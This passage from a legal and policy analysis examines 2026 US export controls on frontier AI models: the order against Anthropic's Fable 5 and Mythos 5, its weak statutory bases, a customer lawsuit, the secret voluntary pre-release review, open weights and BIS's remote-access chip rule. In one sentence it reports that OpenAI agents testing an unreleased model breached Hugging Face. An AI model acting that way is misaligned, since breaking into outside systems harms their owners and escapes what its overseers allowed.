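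There is no public sign that the government ever identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or frontier models in general this way. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick about it in an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked what authority the department had relied on if it had skipped the process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that the restrictions had not gone through an interagency review.

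The missing identification is probably the clearest legal defect in the order. The government could say that interim controls exist for emergencies and that waiting for public comments would defeat their purpose, but the statute allows controls to be imposed quickly only once the agencies have identified a technology. The government could also point to BIS's 2018 request for comments, which included AI, but BIS was then only asking which technologies it should identify.

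### Military intelligence and the whole world

Lutnick's other basis was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which avoids the identification problem because it applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and some embargoed countries. It names agencies in ten countries, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

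The definition of a military-intelligence end use covers only developing, making, operating or maintaining weapons and certain other military items in support of a military-intelligence agency. Hacking a foreign power company might not qualify unless the work involved one of those items. The rule also covers diversion to the agencies themselves, so the government did not have to rely on the end-use definition, but it did have to connect the models to one of those agencies.

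The government can reasonably cite the risk of diversion to justify restricting some foreign customers outside the listed countries. A Chinese agency could use a shell company in Singapore or buy a stolen login in Canada, so a ban limited to customers in China would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Fable 5. The article calls the report curious, because officials would presumably have told Anthropic, which did not mention it.

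A worldwide requirement still stretches the rule too far. Almost anything sold abroad could eventually reach a hostile agency. If that possibility is enough, BIS can use a rule about ten countries to require a license for any export to anyone, and the word "specific" barely limits the rule. BIS also reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so on paper a Canadian programmer at a legal software company faced the same review policy as a GRU officer.

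The way Lutnick eased the order also fits poorly with a worldwide risk of diversion. On 26 June he exempted the foreign employees of more than 100 American organisations, whatever their nationality. Four days later he withdrew the controls after BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* by Fox Business. The main public change between those dates was a better filter, which makes stolen access less useful to a Chinese agency but doesn't make theft less likely. Officials seem to have worried mostly about what the models could do for anyone who got past the safeguards, and military intelligence was the closest available legal category.

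BIS had tools better suited to the stated risk. It could have required licences for access from the listed countries and for customers who showed signs of hiding their identity or location. It could also have used the limits on US persons to stop Anthropic from knowingly serving a listed agency, without having to show that the service was an export.

### Publication and the dormant weight control

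The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had a plausible defence under section 734.7, the EAR's exclusion for published technology and software. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale three days before the order, and the section's definition of "published" includes subscriptions available to anyone who wants to buy the material (eCFR, *Published*).

The publication defence is weak for the model itself. Subscribers to Fable 5 received answers but could not obtain or share the model's weights, so selling subscriptions to the public is hard to describe as publishing the model. The defence is weaker still for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. A customer can publish an individual answer by posting it online, but that does not publish the weights.

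The exclusion makes the government's theory of release harder to defend. If using a model reveals its technology to the user, then Anthropic had offered that technology to almost anyone who would pay. The government would have to argue that access reveals enough to count as a release but not enough to count as publication. It could point to Anthropic's terms, which limit what customers do with answers, and to the countries the company does not serve. Those restrictions might defeat the exclusion, but both the release rule and the exclusion work oddly when the public never receives the item.

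BIS also had a control written specifically for weights, ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June 2026 although BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review thought BIS was unlikely to use this control because it believed the rule had been rescinded. BIS could in principle have resumed enforcing it, probably after warning companies that had relied on its promise not to.

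Enforcing the January 2025 rule would not have produced the result Lutnick wanted. The rule exempted permanent employees of American laboratories from its worldwide requirement, allowed copies in secure foreign data centres run by American companies, and deliberately did not cover API access. It would have restricted Anthropic's ability to hand over the weights, but the Nairobi accountant could still have used them through the API.

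The old entry may have weakened Lutnick's reliance on section 4817. That section's process for emerging technologies excludes any "critical technology" under the law on foreign investment, a category that includes items on the control list for reasons of regional stability. BIS had listed closed weights for that reason. On a literal reading, the entry that BIS was refusing to enforce may therefore have made the same weights ineligible for interim controls. A judge might well reject that reading as too clever, but it shows how poorly the legal bases fitted together.

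### Sanctions law

The Treasury Department has clearer power over services. Its sanctions rest mostly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, restrict transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Supplying a service can be enough to fall under sanctions law, without Treasury having to show that software moved or that the customer learned how it works.

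This makes sanctions a better fit for blocking API access by a particular country or company. They would have been an awkward basis for the June order because the President would have needed an emergency that covered customers in friendly countries. Harvard Law Review considers one candidate, Executive Order 13873 on threats to American communications technology, and finds it unsuitable because it mainly concerns foreign products entering the United States and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

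The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and later strengthened, bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in information or "informational materials". The exemption covers books, films, artworks and news feeds, in any format. Congress wanted Americans to be able to exchange ideas even with people in countries under embargo.

Treasury usually limits the exemption to material that already exists when the parties make their deal. It covers a finished film but may not cover a script that an American writes to order for a sanctioned customer. Although a model's answers look like information, the model writes each one on request, so Treasury could treat them like the commissioned script. The weights exist beforehand and so meet this condition more easily, but it is doubtful whether a file of unreadable numbers is informational.

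Courts have sometimes read the exemption generously. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a ban on new downloads of TikTok, finding that the ban probably violated the exemption because the app carried its users' videos and messages. A language model is different because the company's own system writes the material. Still, the TikTok ruling would have given a customer a serious argument if the government had cut off Fable 5 under IEEPA. Lutnick could not avoid the exemption by relying on ECRA, because Congress barred the government from using ECRA to control items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. However, the exemption does not cover some export-controlled material, and the government could have argued that the models belonged in that category.

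### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, tried to get a court to answer some of these questions. It sued the US government in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party.

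According to MLex's summary of the complaint in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Legion also argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the models and their outputs were informational materials. It asked the judge to set the order aside and sought a preliminary injunction that would have suspended it during the case.

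The department lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit before the court ruled on any of its claims. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reported the dismissal on 31 July. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

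### Why courts seldom decide these questions

Legion would have had a hard case even if the order had stayed in force. ECRA exempts the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the right to ask a court to set aside a decision as arbitrary or unlawful. An exporter therefore generally cannot argue that BIS ignored evidence or failed to explain itself, as a company ordinarily could with another agency. Those would be the most natural objections to a letter that gave no evidence.

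A company can still argue that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, but the test is hard to meet. The textile company Changji Esquel argued that ECRA did not allow listings on human-rights grounds after Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. A plausible reading of ECRA in the company's favour was not enough. That decision would have bound the judge in Legion's case.

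Under that test, the meaning of "export" would have been a risky argument for Legion, since ECRA's definition is open-ended. The missing identification under section 4817 was more promising, because the statute plainly sets out what the agencies must do first. But Legion would also have had to defeat the separate reliance on section 744.22. The mismatch there mostly concerns BIS's own regulation, and a breach of a regulation is harder to present as a violation of a clear command from Congress. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would have been a direct obstacle to Legion's claim under that law. Legion's argument about informational materials could rely on an express limit in ECRA, but Legion would have had to show that a model or its answers clearly qualified.

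Courts can usually still hear constitutional claims, including free speech claims. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and Forecast International cites this as a reason to doubt that a challenge by Anthropic would have succeeded. The article adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had weakened the company's position by writing that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models. That should not matter much legally, since Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, but it would have made Anthropic an awkward opponent of government power in this area.

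A developer could get a fuller hearing by ignoring the order and defending itself against a penalty or prosecution. It could then argue that it had made no export, and the government would have to prove the violation. Few companies would take that risk, because they could face criminal penalties and lose their export privileges. They also need the department's goodwill for future licences. Negotiating is cheaper and usually faster, as it was for Anthropic.

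The government can also end a case by withdrawing the order. A court may still hear the case if it thinks the agency is likely to do the same thing again, but a customer whose service has been restored has little reason to keep paying lawyers. BIS therefore kept its broad reading without having to defend it. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

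## Voluntary review, open models and the end of the weight control, July to December 2026

The Commerce Department withdrew its June letters before any court could rule on them, so developers could not know when it might send another. Over the next five months the White House set up a private pre-release review of closed models that excluded open models. In November BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, the only entry for model weights on its control list, and put new restrictions on chips.

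### The review framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June required the national security agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. The agencies then had to design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

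Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the agencies had met their deadline. On 4 August White House staff went through the final version with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. The White House has not published it, so the public knows only what people briefed on the meetings have told reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the main terms:

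- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly.
- A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably in nearly finished form.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
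- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, rather than a single office.

Nolan takes the limit on employees to mean the developer's own staff. Such a limit would be hard to meet, because laboratories use their unreleased models for research and programming. It would also address a real danger, since OpenAI agents involved in testing an unreleased model had breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, earlier in the year. Yet the framework has no process for companies to publicly disclose incidents that models cause before release, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026).

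The same story reported that companies could not scan or photograph the final text and were more or less relying on memory, so they will struggle to prove that they kept the terms they accepted. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

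### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government had influenced a major release before the framework existed. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the control on Mythos 5, OpenAI began the release of its GPT-5.6 models with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" instead of a public launch. The company said it had shown officials the models and its plans, and that they had requested the limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

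OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described them as vetted by the government. A company that reports its customers keeps more control than one that needs each customer approved. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

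OpenAI described receiving a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal requirement. The request also had a practical advantage for officials, because OpenAI held its models back from nearly everyone, including Americans, and so did not have to sort its users by nationality, which Anthropic would have had to do.

### Whether the review is a licence

Critics argue that a voluntary review becomes a licensing system if companies expect punishment for refusing it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. It also argues that the June order to Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they did not cooperate. Conner wrote both this article and the October one.

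Critics on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the June executive order a de facto involuntary approval regime. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules for advanced AI, objected mainly to the secrecy.

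The administration's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and officials have kept calling the framework voluntary. Developers face no known penalty for declining a review, and releasing a model without one breaks no published rule.

That answer is correct about the formal law, but the critics describe the incentives better. BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter in a day, and a developer is unlikely to get a court to overturn it in time to save a product launch. The evidence that fear motivated OpenAI is still circumstantial. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI very likely did, but it may also have wanted good relations with officials or more time for testing.

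An ordinary licence would give developers protections that the framework apparently lacks, including public rules and a formal decision on each application. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

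### Why the framework leaves out open models

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. The White House has not explained why. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which would make a safety review fairly ineffective, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models to compete with cheap Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open models.

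The second reason is more convincing, and it fits the administration's July 2025 action plan. The first instead supports reviewing open models earlier, so that officials could test what a model does without safeguards before its developer publishes it.

Constitutional risk may have made the exclusion more attractive, though officials have not said so. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. A secret standard with no public route of appeal would fit poorly with that recommendation.

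Not all open-weight developers welcomed the exclusion. Nolan found that some did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Others thought that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would benefit from fewer regulatory obstacles.

### Kimi K3 and the problem of foreign weights

The open models that worry Washington most are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to volunteer for an American review. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are open models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed to a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. By the end of 2026 these models were some months behind the leading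 closed American ones.

Kimi K3 therefore supports the familiar objection that controls on American weights achieve nothing if a buyer can get comparable weights elsewhere. The objection is strong for an American open model that is no better than Kimi K3. A licence requirement would stop the American developer from publishing, and a user in Karachi or Shenzhen would download the Chinese model instead. The main exception would be an American model with one dangerous skill that Kimi K3 lacked, such as designing pathogens.

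The objection is weaker for the best closed models. If their weights are six months ahead of any public ones, keeping them from a foreign buyer protects a six-month lead. That could be valuable if the lead includes new ways to break into computers and defenders use the time to repair their systems. But the control loses its purpose when the lead ends, and a four-year export licence for such a model would last three and a half years longer. The old weight control was at least meant to account for this, with a threshold that would rise as open models improved.

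"Comparable" also has to mean comparable at the dangerous task, because two models can have similar average scores on general tests and differ greatly at finding software flaws. Anthropic found that Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the flaws in the June dispute, but those flaws were minor and already known, so the result is weak evidence of which model could find serious new ones.

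Foreign weights are also only a partial substitute for a hosted service. A company in Nairobi that loses access to a closed model can download Kimi K3, but it must then find chips or pay a host to run it. A hostile intelligence agency would go to that trouble, but a company that wants only a better email assistant may not.

The American government has considered other ways to restrict Chinese models. According to Axios, officials in 2025 discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered using the Entity List, and security agencies considered an advisory against using Chinese models.

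An Entity List designation restricts what people supply to a listed company. If Moonshot were on the list, an American chip seller would need a licence to supply it, and sending it unpublished technical help with the model could also require one. A company in Ohio could still download weights that Moonshot had already published. Axios describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, which overstates what the list does by itself.

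*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious chokepoint because laboratories need large numbers of chips to train a model like Kimi K3. BIS further restricted the supply of those chips in November.

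### Section 744.24 and rented chips

BIS's interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) *IC Design* lists among its changes the removal of ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said this part of the rule formalised the decision it had announced in May 2025. The special rule for weights trained abroad on American chips depended on ECCN 4E091, so it no longer controls anything.

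The new section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips and related software and technology. It requires a licence if the person making the transfer knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

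"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

1. One H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16, or 15,800.
2. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 of these chips.
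3. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 chips do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second.
4. They would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old weight control, but less than four months to do 3 × 10^24, about what OpenAI used for its larger 2025 open model.

BIS thus set the limit far below the size of a cluster that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. That makes sense because it also wants to restrict the running of models. The low limit also makes it harder for a Chinese company to avoid the restriction by dividing a large job among several data centres. Sites that share work and copy data as a single system count together towards the limit.

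The rule depends on who gets the computing power and what they use it for. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s.

| Use of all 2,000 chips | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory trains a model | Yes |
| The same laboratory answers customers' queries with its model | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop recommends products | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
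| A Malaysian bank runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 | No |
| An American laboratory serves a closed model to Malaysian customers | No |

The bank can use a Chinese model freely because section 744.24 does not depend on where the weights came from. In most cases, the American laboratory may install a closed model in the same building without a licence for the weights.

The same rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. So the supplier needs a licence to send chips to the bank in Malaysia, whether or not the bank uses Kimi K3.

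Data centres that were already supplying more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

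### What the rule implies about remote use

BIS attached the new control to a chip's delivery, or to a later change in how a foreign data centre uses it, rather than declaring that renting a chip to a foreign customer exports the chip. This approach would have been largely unnecessary if BIS thought that remote use was already an export. A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips within the United States exports nothing when it takes delivery, so section 744.24 does not ordinarily restrict its foreign customers.

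The rule also leaves out ordinary access to models, because a person in Beijing who queries a closed model in Virginia receives no chip. Heavy use of a model hosted abroad is harder to classify, because section 744.24 covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power. If a Chinese company's queries to a model in Singapore required more than 760 H100s, the host might need a licence for its chips. That requirement would depend on the amount of computing used to answer the queries, regardless of the model's abilities.

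BIS said its purpose was to bring protections on remote access further into line with controls on physical shipments. That wording, too, suggests that the two are legally different. It seems inconsistent with the June letter to Anthropic, in which Lutnick seems to have treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as requiring an export licence.

However, the rule is weaker evidence of BIS's own opinion than it would normally be, because BIS announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS also had practical reasons to control hardware, since it can identify large data centres and their chip suppliers more easily than millions of users. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reads the rule against the 2009 and 2014 cloud opinions, under which data centres could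 sell remote access to customers who could not have imported the chips. BIS has narrowed that freedom for large Chinese customers, but it has neither adopted the June letter's apparent theory as a general rule nor rejected it.

### Allies and the appeal of open weights

The June shutdown showed governments and companies outside the United States that Washington could cut off an American model overnight, even for its allies. Allied governments said little in public about how they would respond. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply when asked in August whether foreign governments might be among the "trusted partners" with early access to new models. The question was about the framework, not the shutdown, and their silence does not show that they were satisfied with either.

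Analysts were more direct. Reddy saw the American measures as a problem for other countries' access to frontier models and for their "AI sovereignty", meaning their ability to use AI without foreign permission. Stratfor warned on 30 June that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. In August, Nolan asked whether the French company Mistral might be an answer to Europe's dependence.

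Open weights are attractive because they protect users from losing access to a model. A hospital in Toronto that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US government later decides. Its patient data stays on site, its engineers can adapt the model, and nobody can replace it with a new version without the hospital's consent.

But the hospital still depends on hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital needs at least seven to hold the weights, and probably a full eight-chip server to leave room for the calculations. If it rents the server from an American cloud company, it again depends on a supplier that must obey American orders. If it buys the server, it will eventually need replacements, and someone must now obtain an American licence before a hospital in Singapore or Brazil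 can get new advanced chips.

The insurance also loses value over time. A downloaded model does not improve unless its developer publishes a successor, and the developer may keep the next one closed. The hospital must find and fix security problems itself or pay someone to do it. If the model is Chinese, the hospital has swapped some dependence on Washington for dependence on a company in Beijing, although Beijing cannot switch off the hospital's existing copy. Keeping a tested open model as a backup is sensible for important services. Relying on one for everything would mean using a model months behind the best closed ones to guard against an interruption like June's, which lasted less than three weeks.

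### The law in December 2026

A developer that publishes its weights without restrictions on sharing them still needs no export licence. Section 734.7 of the EAR makes exceptions to this rule for some encryption software and firearm files, but not for AI models. The voluntary framework does not cover open models. Americans still may not knowingly help a foreign weapons programme use one. If BIS sent a developer a letter shortly before a planned release, the weights would be subject to the EAR because they were unpublished, but the developer could argue that the release itself would take them outside the regulations. No court has decided that point.

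Developers can supply closed weights privately with fewer restrictions than existed on paper a year earlier. With ECCN 4E091 gone, these weights most likely fall under EAR99, however much computing went into training them. A laboratory can send them without a licence to a bank in Singapore or a cloud company's data centre in São Paulo, or sell them to an unlisted private company in China, so long as no embargo, Entity List designation or prohibited use applies. Foreign engineers at an American laboratory can generally handle the weights without a deemed export licence.

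Few leading laboratories would sell a frontier model's weights to a Chinese company, and BIS could forbid such a sale by letter as soon as it found out. Still, in December the Commerce Department had no standing rule that specifically required a licence for one, although in June it had required a licence before a Canadian could use Fable 5.

The rules for API service are mostly unchanged. A foreign customer's query to a model in the United States is probably not an export, although the answer may contain controlled technology. Installing the weights on a server abroad is an export, but it usually needs no licence. Commerce has withdrawn the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but has not renounced the power to impose a similar one, so a developer of a powerful closed model has good reason to talk to the government before release.

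No listed control has replaced ECCN 4E091. BIS could create one quickly through the temporary 0Y521 series, as Mayer Brown suggested after the June letter. A public entry would clearly be better than private letters, but it would still have to describe an item, such as weights or software with certain abilities. Unless BIS also changed its definition of an export, the entry would restrict only copies of the model, and foreign customers could still query it.

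Broader proposals before Congress include Lawler's remote access bill and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the rules it wants.
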